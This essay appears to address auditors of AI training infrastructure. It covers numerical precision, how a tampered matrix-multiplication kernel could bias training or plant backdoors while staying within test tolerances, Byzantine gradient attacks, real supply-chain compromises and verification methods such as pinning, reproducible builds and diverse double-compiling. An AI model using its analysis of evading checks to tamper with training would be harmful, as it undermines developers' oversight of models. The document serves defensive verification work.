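In 2020 NVIDIA introduced TF32, a faster way to multiply 32-bit numbers, with its A100 chip. TF32 keeps FP32's 8 exponent bits, but the chip reads only the first 10 of each input's 23 mantissa bits, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). That makes the inputs about 8,000 times coarser. Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should return it unchanged, can therefore change it. NVIDIA made TF32 the default for training with 32-bit variables on that generation of chips and advertised that scripts needed no changes.

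PyTorch allowed TF32 by default from version 1.7 to 1.11. Version 1.12 turned it off for matrix multiplications, but it remains on for convolutions. The same script could therefore compute matrix products in different precisions depending on the release. In the forum thread *CPU/GPU results inconsistent with matrix multiplication*, a user found large differences between CPU and GPU results. These shrank to a reasonable size when the user turned off TF32, a setting they had not known about.

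A strict numerical comparison would have caught the change to TF32 at once. Dropping 13 mantissa bits can alter an input by nearly 0.001, hundreds of times PyTorch's default tolerance for FP32. But engineers mostly judged TF32 by whether networks still trained well. In the slides *Training Neural Networks with Tensor Cores*, Stosic reports an experiment that trained the image classifier DenseNet201 with 60 random seeds. Average accuracy was 77.53% with FP32 and 77.54% with TF32, while individual runs varied by up to half a percentage point. This is good evidence that TF32 didn't harm that network's accuracy. But a test of average accuracy wouldn't reveal a hidden trigger, and a laboratory that trains a very large model once has no such set of runs to compare.

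DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found a less visible loss of precision when it trained a large model in FP8. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Tensor Cores in its H800 chips kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products, far fewer than FP32 arithmetic would. For sums of 4,096 terms, the largest relative error was nearly 2%, more than PyTorch's default tolerance for BF16. Some FP8 frameworks used this limited precision by default. DeepSeek's engineers worked around it by moving each partial sum to ordinary FP32 units after every 128 terms. They found the problem by measuring the arithmetic themselves, which few library users do.

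Similar choices remain in current software. By default, PyTorch allows some chips to reduce intermediate sums to BF16 during BF16 multiplications. On AMD's MI200 chips, the FP16 matrix instructions replace the very smallest numbers with zero. Gradients contain many such numbers, so this can stop some models from training properly. To avoid this, PyTorch by default requests a different implementation in the backward pass. A checker therefore has to record a run's precision settings as well as its software versions, and must not assume that the forward and backward passes use the same arithmetic.

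### Why systematic error outgrows random error

Suppose that each training step adds an error to a weight, and that the errors are independent and average zero. The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. If each error has a standard deviation of σ, then after n steps

variance = nσ², so standard deviation = σ√n

So 100 times as many steps produce only 10 times as much accumulated error. A systematic error b has nothing to cancel it, so after n steps it amounts to

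b + b + … + b = nb

The accumulated bias nb equals the random error σ√n when n = (σ/b)². However small b is, the accumulated bias eventually exceeds the random error, but halving b quadruples the n required.

In BF16, the rounding error for a result just above 1 is between −0.0039 and +0.0039. If all values in that range are equally likely, the standard deviation is the range's width divided by √12, or about 0.0023. A tampered kernel might also shift each result by 0.0001. That shift is 160 times smaller than PyTorch's tolerance of 0.016, but the accumulated shift exceeds the accumulated rounding error after about 510 steps. The following table uses the size of one step's gradient as its unit.

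| Steps | Accumulated rounding error | Accumulated shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 510 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.71 | 10 |

The example assumes that the gradient stays the same size and that rounding errors are independent, and neither is true in real training. The figure of 0.0023 also applies only to values just above a power of two, because relative rounding error halves as values approach the next power of two. With a more typical average of about 0.0017, the crossing comes after about 275 steps.

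A shift can also outgrow the rounding error without doing harm. After 100,000 steps the shift has added up to 10 units, but the gradients have added up to 100,000. If the kernel made every gradient 0.01% too large, the effect would be the same as raising the learning rate by 0.01%, which would be harmless. Adam, the most common method for updating weights, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so it would remove nearly all of the effect. To do damage, the shift has to point in a different direction from the gradient, for instance by always being positive, whatever the gradient's sign.

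Even then, it has to compete with a larger source of noise than rounding. Each batch of examples gives a different gradient, and for a single weight this variation can be as large as the gradient itself. A shift of 0.0001 would need (1/0.0001)², or 100 million, steps to outgrow it, far more than a normal training run has. A coordinated shift across many weights needs far fewer steps, because the noise in different weights partly cancels while the shift adds up. With a million weights and independent noise, it would dominate the movement along its own direction after about 100 steps. But the noise isn't fully independent in practice, and training can counteract the drift, since a drift that raises the loss changes the later gradients. These figures explain why a small coordinated bias deserves attention, but they don't predict how much damage it would do.

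### Finding the shift by averaging

Averaging works for the checker as well as for the attacker. Someone with a more precise reference result can subtract it from each of the kernel's outputs, keep the plus and minus signs, and take the mean. Over N outputs, random rounding leaves an uncertainty of about 0.0023/√N in the mean, while the shift stays at 0.0001. It stands out at five standard deviations, a level that chance very rarely reaches, when

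N = (5 × 0.0023/0.0001)² ≈ 12,700

(This result uses the unrounded standard deviation, 0.002255.) One product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices has almost 17 million entries, so such a test takes very little compute.

Averaging the signed errors reveals the shift reliably only if the shift is always present and the checker knows its direction. If the kernel raises some entries and lowers others in a pattern unknown to the checker, the signed average can be zero. The checker could look for a wider spread of errors instead, but the shift increases the variance by only about 0.2%. Detecting that would take around 5 million outputs, which is feasible, but the checker would also need to know exactly what the variance should be. Few checkers will know this, because ordinary rounding error varies twofold with the size of the numbers.

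If a shift occurs in only 1% of calls, the average shift is a hundredth as large, so the checker needs 10,000 times as many outputs, or about 127 million, sampled across all calls. If the shift occurs only under a condition that the test inputs never meet, the checker won't detect it, however many outputs those inputs produce.

Amazon's overlap score would not catch such a small bias either. For bell-shaped errors, a shift of 0.0001 would lower the score only from 1 to about 0.9998, and a shift six times as large would still leave it above the 0.99 limit.

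A checker who has a trusted copy of the same kernel can run a more sensitive test by comparing the outputs bit for bit. BF16 cannot represent 1.0001, so the kernel has to apply the shift before the final rounding. Most results then round to the same number as before, and only about one in 78 moves to the neighbouring number, which a tolerance test does not detect. The bit-for-bit comparison fails at the first result that moves, typically within a hundred or so outputs, whatever the direction of the shift. Comparing against a different correct kernel is less useful, because a different order of addition also moves some results to a neighbouring number.

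Untampered hardware can also produce errors whose signed average differs from zero, so a nonzero average isn't proof of tampering. AMD documents that its MI300 chips round down as they accumulate when multiplying in TF32. According to PyTorch, this gives results a small negative bias, typically a few thousandths, whereas NVIDIA's chips round to the nearest number and show errors a third to a half as large. A checker who finds a bias has to compare it with the chip's known behaviour before drawing conclusions.

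### Rounding that made training collapse

For over two years, people who trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reported that training with FlashAttention in BF16 went well for several thousand steps and then failed when the loss shot up. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced the failure to a rounding error biased in one direction, which occurred without any tampering.

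Their model had 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that perform attention separately from one another. They trained it on web text with four A100 chips, using BF16 in the forward pass, FP32 in the backward pass, and about 524,000 tokens per step. They recorded the batch order from a run that had failed and reused it in every later experiment, so any difference had to come from the change they had made.

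They then narrowed down the cause by elimination. FlashAttention processes its matrices in blocks, but training still failed with the blocks turned off. The weights of the second layer's attention were growing abnormally. Training failed even when only that layer used FlashAttention, and switching that layer alone to standard attention prevented the failure. Computing the output of six of that layer's twelve heads in FP32 also kept training stable. Finally, they found that only one matrix product needed the extra precision.

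That product is the step in which attention combines information from different tokens. Attention first computes a row of scores for each token and turns them into weights,

P̄ = exp(S − m)

where S holds the scores and m is the largest score in the row. It then computes the product P̄V, where V holds a list of numbers for each token, and divides by the sum of the weights to get its output O. The highest-scoring token has a weight of exp(0), which is exactly 1. If several tokens tie for the highest score, several weights are exactly 1.

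A weight of exactly 1 leaves the corresponding numbers in V unchanged. In the affected heads, some columns of V were mostly negative, so the kernel was adding negative BF16 numbers of similar size. Such a sum often needs one more binary digit than BF16 has, so the kernel rounds that digit away. If the digit is 0, the error is tiny. If it is 1, the large terms alone add up to a value exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, and the many small terms push the sum slightly past the middle, so it rounds to the more negative number. Large errors therefore nearly always went in the same direction, even though each rounding followed the standard rule.

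Qiu and Yao give an example in which the exact sum is about −4.704 and the BF16 result is −4.71875. The error of 0.015 is about a fifth of what PyTorch's default tolerance allows for a number of that size, so a test with that tolerance would not have flagged it.

The backward pass turned this bias into a wrong weight update. To save time, FlashAttention computes a shortcut value for each token,

δ = the sum over columns of dO × O

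where dO is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. In the columns where O was too negative, dO tended to be negative as well, so their product made δ too large. The resulting error in the gradient of one of the head's weight matrices was approximately

α × (sum of the errors in δ over all tokens) × R

where α is a constant and R is a matrix that looked much the same for different tokens and at different steps. Over the hundred steps that Qiu and Yao examined before the collapse, the sum of the errors in δ was consistently positive. Each step therefore pushed the weights along nearly the same direction R, until the weights and the numbers passing through the network grew so large that training broke down.

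Systematic error accumulated in this real training run only because the rounding errors had a consistent sign and also a direction, which came from the model, that stayed the same from step to step. Qiu and Yao suggest that certain changes to the network's design prevent such failures because they make the direction less similar between steps, even when the rounding errors remain.

Their repair changes only how the kernel chooses m. When several tokens tie for the highest score, the kernel subtracts a larger number, so that every weight falls below 1. In exact arithmetic this doesn't change the result, because the later division cancels it. Subtracting a small fixed amount everywhere did not work, because it introduced its own one-sided rounding error. With the repair, the small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without collapsing under two update methods, and a larger version trained for 100,000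 steps.

The finding concerns one failure in one kind of model, and Qiu and Yao don't claim that it extends to FP8 or to much larger models. They saw similar patterns in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B but were careful not to predict that it would fail. Low-precision training can also fail without such an explanation. They cite earlier work in which about 10% of GPT-2 runs diverged in pure BF16 and none did in TF32.

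The results were consistent on an A100, an RTX 4090 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, so running the same method on a different maker's chip would have reproduced the bias rather than exposed it. Tests on random matrices would probably have missed it too, because such matrices rarely contain tied scores and columns with mostly one sign. The test most likely to reveal it is a signed comparison with FP32, using matrices recorded from the run shortly before the collapse.

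The case shows that errors well within tolerance can steer training into failure. It is much weaker evidence that someone could steer training towards a chosen behaviour, because the direction R emerged from the network rather than being selected. An attacker who only wants to spoil a run would not need to choose the direction, and a kernel with this flaw would look like one written in good faith, as the original was.

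### Harm hidden in the variation between batches

Research on distributed training offers an older example of harmful updates that look normal. Many machines compute gradients on their own share of the data, and a server combines them. The server can guard against faulty or malicious machines by discarding gradients that lie far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how to defeat this defense. The malicious machines estimate how much the honest machines' gradients vary, then all submit values shifted by a small multiple of that variation. The server can't distinguish these values from the gradients of an unusual batch.

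In experiments, attackers who controlled 20% of the machines reduced the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. They also planted backdoors in two classifiers without hurting their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Small, consistent changes to gradients can therefore implant a chosen behaviour. But these attackers had data and the current model, so they could calculate how to change the gradients, which a multiplication kernel normally can't do. They also hid their changes in the variation between batches. If that variation is about as large as the gradient, it is hundreds of times larger than BF16 rounding error.

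Later defences rely on this variation averaging out. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that attackers who coordinate their changes over time can defeat rules that limit their influence in each round. They proposed that each machine send a running average of its gradients, and that the server limit how much any one average can change the result. These averages vary less than single gradients, so a persistent shift is harder to hide.

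Comparing results across machines doesn't detect a tampered kernel library if every machine runs it, because the results then match. In a project run by several states, the comparison would be more informative if some members used software from a different supplier, though they would have to allow for differences between the two suppliers' software that aren't caused by tampering.

### When training and inference kernels disagree

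Reinforcement learning has made tiny differences between kernels a practical problem. In this stage of training, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Laboratories usually generate the answers with an *inference engine*, software built to run finished models quickly, and compute the updates with a separate training framework. Both hold the same weights, but they use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

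The update rule assumes that the answers came from exactly the model it is updating. The error in that assumption grows with the length of the answer, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two programs' log probabilities for each token differ by a random amount of about 0.01, the differences add up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 over 10,000 tokens, and the programs' probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 2.7. A systematic difference of the same size would add up to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

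In 2025 several groups traced unstable training to this mismatch. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues attributed the mismatch largely to BF16's coarse rounding and found that switching both programs to FP16, which has three more mantissa bits, made training more stable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab rewrote kernels so that generation and training gave bit-for-bit identical results. Their run then stayed stable without any correction for the mismatch, while an uncorrected run with ordinary kernels collapsed. Other groups keep the mismatch and adjust each token's weight in the update according to how far the two probabilities differ.

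These failures, like the one in FlashAttention, were accidental and led to breakdown rather than to any chosen behaviour. They do mean that a checker has to cover the inference engine as well, since altered kernels there could influence training without any change to the training framework.

They also give the checker a useful measurement. A laboratory that logs how far the two programs' probabilities differ already compares two sets of kernels on real data at every step, and a sudden change in the difference after a software update would deserve an explanation. However, the comparison can't detect errors that both programs share, and both may well call the same cuBLAS library.

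## Establishing which code runs

Comparing a kernel's outputs bit for bit with those of a trusted copy can expose even a tiny change in its results. But the checker first needs a trusted copy, and has to know that the training job runs the kernel that was tested. The usual procedure is to list everything the job loads, record hashes, pin versions, verify signatures, rebuild whatever has public source code, and compare builds made by separate parties.

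Five attacks between 2022 and 2026 show how useful these steps are. None altered a model's arithmetic, since the attackers wanted passwords, keys or control of machines. But kernel libraries reach users by similar routes. Installing PyTorch on Linux normally fetches cuBLAS and cuDNN as separate packages, often from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which delivered the malicious code in three of the five attacks.

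### Listing what a job loads

A checker can start with the list of installed packages, but a job may load files that aren't on it. Linux keeps a map of the files in each running process's memory, and this map shows which copy of a library the job is using. It may not be the genuine copy, because an administrator can set an environment variable that puts another library ahead of it. The checker should read the map several times during a run, since cuDNN loads some of its libraries only when a program first needs them.

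Python can also run code that the training script never imports. In October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a common interface to many language models. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware used Python's startup hooks, files that Python reads whenever it starts. It therefore ran even in programs that never loaded LiteLLM, according to *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026). A training job in the same Python environment would have run it too, so the list has to include startup files.

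It also has to include plug-ins. Rahaman and colleagues, who built the malicious runtime extension described earlier, found that what an extension can access depends on the framework. An optimiser registered with ONNX Runtime can read and change gradients and weights during training, while a plug-in for TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running finished models, receives only the inputs it declares. In PyTorch, code can get similar access through hooks, which are functions attached to a layer or a gradient. A hook needs no file of its own, so the checker has to look for hooks inside the running job. None of the five malware scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tried flagged their extension, so scanning is no substitute for these checks.

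A library file can contain many GPU programs, usually machine code for several chip generations and some PTX for the driver to compile. NVIDIA's cuobjdump lists and extracts them. A profiler can record the names of the kernels that run, although a tampered kernel can keep its original name.

Triton, XLA, PyTorch's compile mode and the NVIDIA driver can all cache compiled kernels on disk to avoid recompiling them. These caches are easy to overlook, but someone who replaces a cached kernel can change what a job computes without altering the compiler or any source code. The safest practice is to start with an empty cache, compile on a machine that the checker controls, hash the resulting kernels, and give the job read-only access to them.

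Auto-tuning picks kernels by timing them. Timing noise can lead two untampered machines to save different kernels, which makes their caches harder to compare. XLA can save its tuning choices to a file and reload them, so two parties can compile with the same choices.

A complete list rules out components that nobody knew about, but it doesn't show whether the listed components are genuine. The list is also unreliable if it comes from a compromised machine. After the October attack, LiteLLM advised victims not to begin by running pip, Python's installer, because the malware would launch again every time Python started, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Copying the disk and examining the copy on another machine is safer, though this misses anything that exists only in memory.

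### Hashes and pinned versions

A *hash* is a short number computed from a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same one. If a file's hash matches the one on record, the file has not changed since someone made the record. *Pinning* a component means fixing its exact version, and preferably its hash, so that the installer refuses anything else.

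Pinned hashes would have stopped the attack on Triton users in December 2022. PyTorch's developers distributed Triton for their nightly test versions as a package named torchtriton, hosted on their own index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI. Because pip gave PyPI precedence, people who installed a nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package, according to PyTorch's incident report.

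The package contained a malicious program that ran when a script imported Triton. It collected system information, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. The attacker's package had replaced a machine learning compiler, but the attacker used it only to steal data. If the hash had been pinned, pip would have rejected the package regardless of its name or version number. Users of PyTorch's stable versions were not affected. The developers renamed their package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

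LiteLLM was first compromised on 24 March 2026. Attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). People who installed the package without specifying a version could have received one of them. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its developers had pinned the versions of its components.

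LiteLLM's developers believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran whenever they built a release. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that the build script always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash. When attackers published a malicious version, the script installed it. A laboratory should therefore pin its compilers, scanners and other build tools as well as the libraries that end up in the training job.

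Pinning to a commit hash is safer than pinning to a tag. A tag is a label that someone with enough access can move to different code, whereas a commit hash is computed from the code and its history, so it always refers to the same code. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers also poisoned 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, the platform where many projects keep their source code and run their builds.

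For NVIDIA chips, the pinned set has to include the driver, because two clusters with identical containers but different drivers can compile the same PTX into different machine code.

Pinning rules out unnoticed replacement, but it preserves whatever the laboratory first accepted, including a backdoor. It also delays security fixes. A compromise is to wait before adopting new releases. A week's delay would have avoided LiteLLM's malicious versions, which PyPI carried for less than two hours each time, and the malicious torchtriton package, which was available for up to five days. It would not have been enough for XZ Utils, whose backdoor was discovered nearly five weeks after the first affected release.

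Hashing a file on disk also doesn't detect changes made after the code is loaded. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *GPUBreach* by altering cuBLAS code in the memory of a workstation GPU with error correction off.

### What a signature proves

A software maker signs a file by using a secret key to compute a value, the signature, from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, someone with the secret key signed this exact file, and nobody without the key has changed it since. But the key may have been stolen, or its owner may have signed malicious code by mistake or on purpose.

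In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA and leaked two of its code-signing certificates along with their secret keys. A certificate ties a key to a named company. Both certificates had expired, in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it made an exception for certain old certificates. Security researchers soon found hacking tools that carried NVIDIA's signature.

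A checker could have caught these files by rejecting signatures from expired certificates unless a trusted timestamp showed that the files were signed before expiry. Comparing the files against a list of hashes of genuine NVIDIA files would also have exposed them. The certificates were for Windows, while training clusters mostly run Linux and use a separate key to verify packages from NVIDIA's repositories. NVIDIA replaced that key in April 2022 without linking the change to the theft. The case still shows that NVIDIA's name on a signature isn't enough, and that a checker needs to know which keys are still trustworthy.

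LiteLLM's second compromise, on 21 October 2026, did not require a stolen signing key. According to IT-Administrator, the developers had responded to the March attack by signing their container images, making version tags unchangeable, and allowing only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish releases. But in the week of the second compromise, they had temporarily given two engineers wider release rights so they could deliver fixes every day.

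The attackers got in with a master key that had been exposed since May. LiteLLM had committed it to a public repository by mistake, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October, the attackers used the key to obtain access tokens for three engineers' GitHub accounts.

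The attackers used one account to change the release process and start a release, another to approve it, and a third to delete records of what had happened. LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. Checking the signature would not have protected these users, because the signature was genuine.

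A build record identifies the source repository and process used to produce a file. Help Net Security reports that the record for LiteLLM's container image listed the repository as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the name with the expected one would have rejected the image.

For closed-source libraries such as cuBLAS, signatures and hashes are almost the only evidence of origin that outsiders have. They can show that a file came from NVIDIA, but they can't rule out tampering by an employee or an intruder there.

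### Rebuilding from source

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who starts from the same source code, with the same tools and instructions, gets exactly the same file. This is a property of the build process, and the program itself can be anything, including a kernel whose results vary from run to run. Checking a reproducible build takes four steps:

1. The maker publishes the exact version of the source code, the versions of all build tools, and the options.
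2. Several parties obtain the source code and build the program on machines they control.
3. Each party publishes the hash of its result before seeing the others' hashes.
4. They compare these hashes with one another and with the hash of the maker's file, and investigate any difference.

Many differences in compiled output have innocent causes. The output may include the date, a folder name or the order in which the compiler read the files. Developers have to remove these details or hold them constant before a difference is useful evidence of tampering.

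If all the files match, nobody added malicious code only to the maker's build. A match doesn't rule out malicious source code or a doctored compiler that every party used.

An independent rebuild from the official source code would have exposed the tampering in LiteLLM's October release, because the rebuilt package would have differed from the published one. According to IT-Administrator, the official code for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware because the altered process had built the package from the lookalike repository. But the attackers had enough access that they could perhaps have put the malware in the official repository. The rebuilt package would then have matched, and someone would have had to find the malware by reading the source code.

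After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers compared every release from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding source code on GitHub and published the hashes of the clean releases. This comparison is easier for a package that is mostly readable Python than for compiled kernels, which don't resemble their source code.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system, shows that it matters where source code comes from. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for over two years, became a maintainer, and released two versions containing the backdoor in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that remote logins on his test machine had become slow, traced the cause to XZ, and reported the backdoor on 29 March.

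Most of the malicious code was in XZ's public repository, disguised as test data for the compression tools. The instructions that activated it appeared only in a build script in the release archive, the bundle of source code from which many Linux distributions build their packages. When a distribution built XZ from this archive, the script inserted the hidden code into a library. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded this library, and the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through that program.

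Jia Tan had signed the archives, so the signatures were valid. Two parties who rebuilt XZ from the same archive could have obtained identical files, both with the backdoor. If one of them had built from the public repository instead, their files would have differed. Comparing the archive directly with the repository would also have revealed the extra instructions, but release archives normally contain some generated files that repositories lack, which made the change somewhat harder to notice.

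The following table gives the cheapest check that would have caught each attack.

| Attack | What the attackers controlled | Valid signature | Cheapest effective check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA certificates, 2022 | two expired certificates and their keys | yes | reject expired certificates |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | a package name on PyPI | pip required none | pinned hash |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | a maintainer's role and the release archive | yes | compare the archive with the repository |
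| LiteLLM, March 2026 | credentials for publishing on PyPI | pip required none | pinned hash |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | the release process | yes | check the repository name in the build record |

Separate parties can rebuild PyTorch, Triton and XLA for GPUs and use their own builds to compile the kernels for a training step. If they fix the tuning choices and use the same version of ptxas, they can also compare the resulting machine code. A difference may reveal a doctored copy of XLA or Triton. But if that version of ptxas is doctored, every party will get the same malicious result.

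Outsiders can't rebuild cuBLAS, cuDNN or ptxas, so the most they can do is obtain copies by different routes and compare hashes. In a project run by several states, each state could download them separately, without telling the supplier which copy the project will use. If the hashes match, nobody has sent the project a special version, but NVIDIA's standard version could still contain a backdoor.

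### Diverse double-compiling

The self-copying compiler backdoor that Thompson described survives an ordinary rebuild. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for it and described the test in a 2005 paper and then in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

Suppose that A is the compiler program under suspicion, S is its source code, and A was made by compiling S with an earlier copy of itself. The checker also needs a second compiler, T, that can compile S and comes from a different origin. The test then has three steps:

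1. Compile S with T. Call the resulting program B₁.
2. Compile S again, this time with B₁. Call the result B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ normally differs from A because T and A translate the same source code into different machine instructions. But if A has not been tampered with, both programs are faithful translations of S, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Compiling S with B₁ should then produce a program identical to A, which came from compiling S with an untampered copy of itself.

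If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, B₁ and B₂ are both clean, so B₂ differs from A and the comparison exposes the backdoor. T may have bugs, produce slow programs or contain a backdoor of its own, as long as nothing in it affects the result when it compiles S. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

The compiler has to be deterministic, and the checker needs its complete source code and the exact options used to build A. A difference can also have an innocent cause. Wheeler first tried the method on a small C compiler and had to deal with ordinary bugs before the files matched. He later applied it successfully to GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, using Intel's compiler as T. A match shows that A corresponds to S, but someone still has to read S to find out whether it is malicious.

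An auditor cannot apply the test to ptxas without its source code, because both steps compile that code. Comparing versions of ptxas doesn't solve the problem. They may produce different machine code because NVIDIA has improved the optimisations, and all of them could contain a backdoor.

If the checker had ptxas's source code, the test would need a small change. ptxas runs on an ordinary processor but produces code for GPUs, so it doesn't compile itself, and NVIDIA must have built it with another compiler. If that compiler was GCC, for example, the checker would compile GCC's source code with T, use the resulting GCC to compile ptxas's source code, and then compare the result with NVIDIA's file.

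NVIDIA could let inspectors check on its premises whether the ptxas it ships matches its source code, without publishing that code. Huawei let British inspectors do a similar check with its private source code. The inspectors would also have to read the ptxas source code, because a match alone wouldn't rule out a backdoor in the source.

### Replacing the closed kernels

A laboratory can also remove some closed-source software from the training job by replacing the kernels in cuBLAS and cuDNN with kernels built from CUTLASS, generated by Triton or written by its own engineers. Inspectors could then read the source code of every kernel, rebuild it and compare the results. NVIDIA, a packager or an intruder could no longer hide a change in a ready-made kernel before the library is delivered.

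But the closed assembler, driver and firmware remain, and CUTLASS kernels normally also need NVCC. Triton doesn't need NVCC, and the open-source compiler Clang can replace NVCC for translating much CUDA code into PTX.

Laboratories may also overlook a library that is still in use. For example, PyTorch's compile mode generates Triton kernels for many operations, but by default it usually calls cuBLAS for matrix multiplications. A profiler can show whether cuBLAS has been called. Where possible, it is better to remove the closed library from the container, so that an operation without a replacement fails with an error.

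Some open kernels also change after compilation. Early versions of DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's open-source library for FP8 multiplication (2025), included a script that made some multiplications more than 10% faster by flipping individual bits in the machine code that ptxas had produced. The optimisation was harmless and openly described, but it meant that the code that ran differed from ptxas's output. A checker therefore has to hash the final version and account for every step that led to it.

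The laboratory's own engineers can also make mistakes, or be the attackers. Far more people use cuBLAS than any laboratory's private kernels, so its ordinary bugs are more likely to be found. Malicious changes can also go unnoticed in public code if few people read it, as happened with XZ. Replacement is most useful when the new kernels are few and simple enough for inspectors to read in full. That is realistic for a language model, which uses a small set of operations repeatedly, but the simplest kernels are also very slow.

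In *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022), Simon Boehm compared the speed of his own matrix multiplication kernels with that of cuBLAS, using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on a workstation GPU. His first, straightforward kernel reached only 1.3% of cuBLAS's speed. A series of optimisations raised this to about 94% but made the code much longer and more complicated. He did not use Tensor Cores, which training relies on and which are harder to program well.

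NVIDIA designed CUTLASS with techniques similar to those in cuBLAS, and it can come close to cuBLAS's speed when its users choose the right tile sizes. In *CUDA-Free Inference for LLMs*, Hoque, Wright and colleagues (2024) replaced all the main kernels in two 8-billion-parameter language models with Triton kernels, including those for matrix multiplication and attention. The models then generated text at 76% to 78% of their usual speed on an H100, and at 62% to 82% on an A100.

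These figures are from 2024 and cover running finished models, so they are only a rough guide to training today. If training slowed to 77% of its normal speed, a 100-day run would take about 130 days. For a large run, an extra month on the whole cluster would be very expensive. A laboratory could instead train with cuBLAS and use the open kernels to recompute a sample of its results. This costs much less, but the training job would still depend on the closed library.

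## Testing a library against an independent reference

Outsiders can't rebuild cuBLAS, but anyone with a suitable chip can run it and compare its results with those of a reference implementation. What the test can reveal depends on the reference, the inputs, the error measure, and the number of results compared.

### Choosing the reference

The easiest reference is the same multiplication in higher precision, for example 64-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Its rounding error is negligible compared with BF16's, so it suits the signed average described earlier. But an untampered kernel also makes rounding errors, so the checker still has to decide how much error is normal.

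A second library from another supplier is unlikely to contain the same malicious change, but it adds its own rounding errors. If the two libraries' errors are independent and similar in size, the checker needs twice as many results to find the same bias. The second library may also be nondeterministic. When Möller and colleagues compared six libraries, they had to disable the GPU version of Apple's library because its results changed from run to run.

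The strictest reference is a program that reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly, including its rounding errors. An untampered kernel's output has to match the program's output in every bit, so the check needs no tolerance for numerical differences. Writing such a program requires knowing how the Tensor Cores add numbers, which NVIDIA does not fully document.

### How Hawkeye recovers a chip's arithmetic

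Badash and colleagues worked out these details by experiment and built the results into a simulator called Hawkeye. They wrote small GPU programs that call the Tensor Core instruction directly on 16 × 16 tiles, for which the chip computes

D = C + AB

Each entry of D is the sum of 16 products and a running total from C. The researchers chose inputs for which different ways of adding these terms give different answers.

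To find the order of addition, they tried different groups of terms. They gave the terms in a group values of about a million, with signs that made them cancel, and gave all other terms values of about a millionth. If the chip adds up the group separately, the large values cancel before any small ones are added, and the result is the same as if the group had been zero. Otherwise, adding small values to a large one loses some of them to rounding, and the result changes. On Ampere chips, such as the A100, the only group that passed this test was the running total with the first eight products. So the chip adds those nine terms in one operation and then adds the other eight products to the result. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 17 terms at once.

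One test of internal precision had the chip compute 1 − 1 + 2⁻ᶜ for increasing values of c. The exact answer is 2⁻ᶜ, but the chip returns zero once that term is too small to register next to 1. The smallest term that survived on Ampere was 2⁻²⁴, and Hopper keeps one more bit.

They found that the chip rounds by dropping the digits that don't fit. To test this, they replaced the last term with values between those the chip can hold. A term of 0.75 × 2⁻²⁴ came back as 0, which rules out rounding to the nearest number, because 2⁻²⁴ is nearer. A term of −0.5 × 2⁻²⁴ also came back as 0, but always rounding down would have given −2⁻²⁴.

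Other tests showed that the chip multiplies FP16 numbers exactly, even when the product is too large for FP16, and how it treats numbers very close to zero. Together, the tests give a procedure for each group of terms:

1. Multiply each pair of inputs exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent in the group and shift the other terms to match it, dropping any digits that fall off the end.
3. Add the shifted terms as whole numbers.
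4. Drop the digits that don't fit into the FP32 result.

A CPU can follow this procedure with whole-number arithmetic, which adds no rounding, and get the same bits as the GPU.

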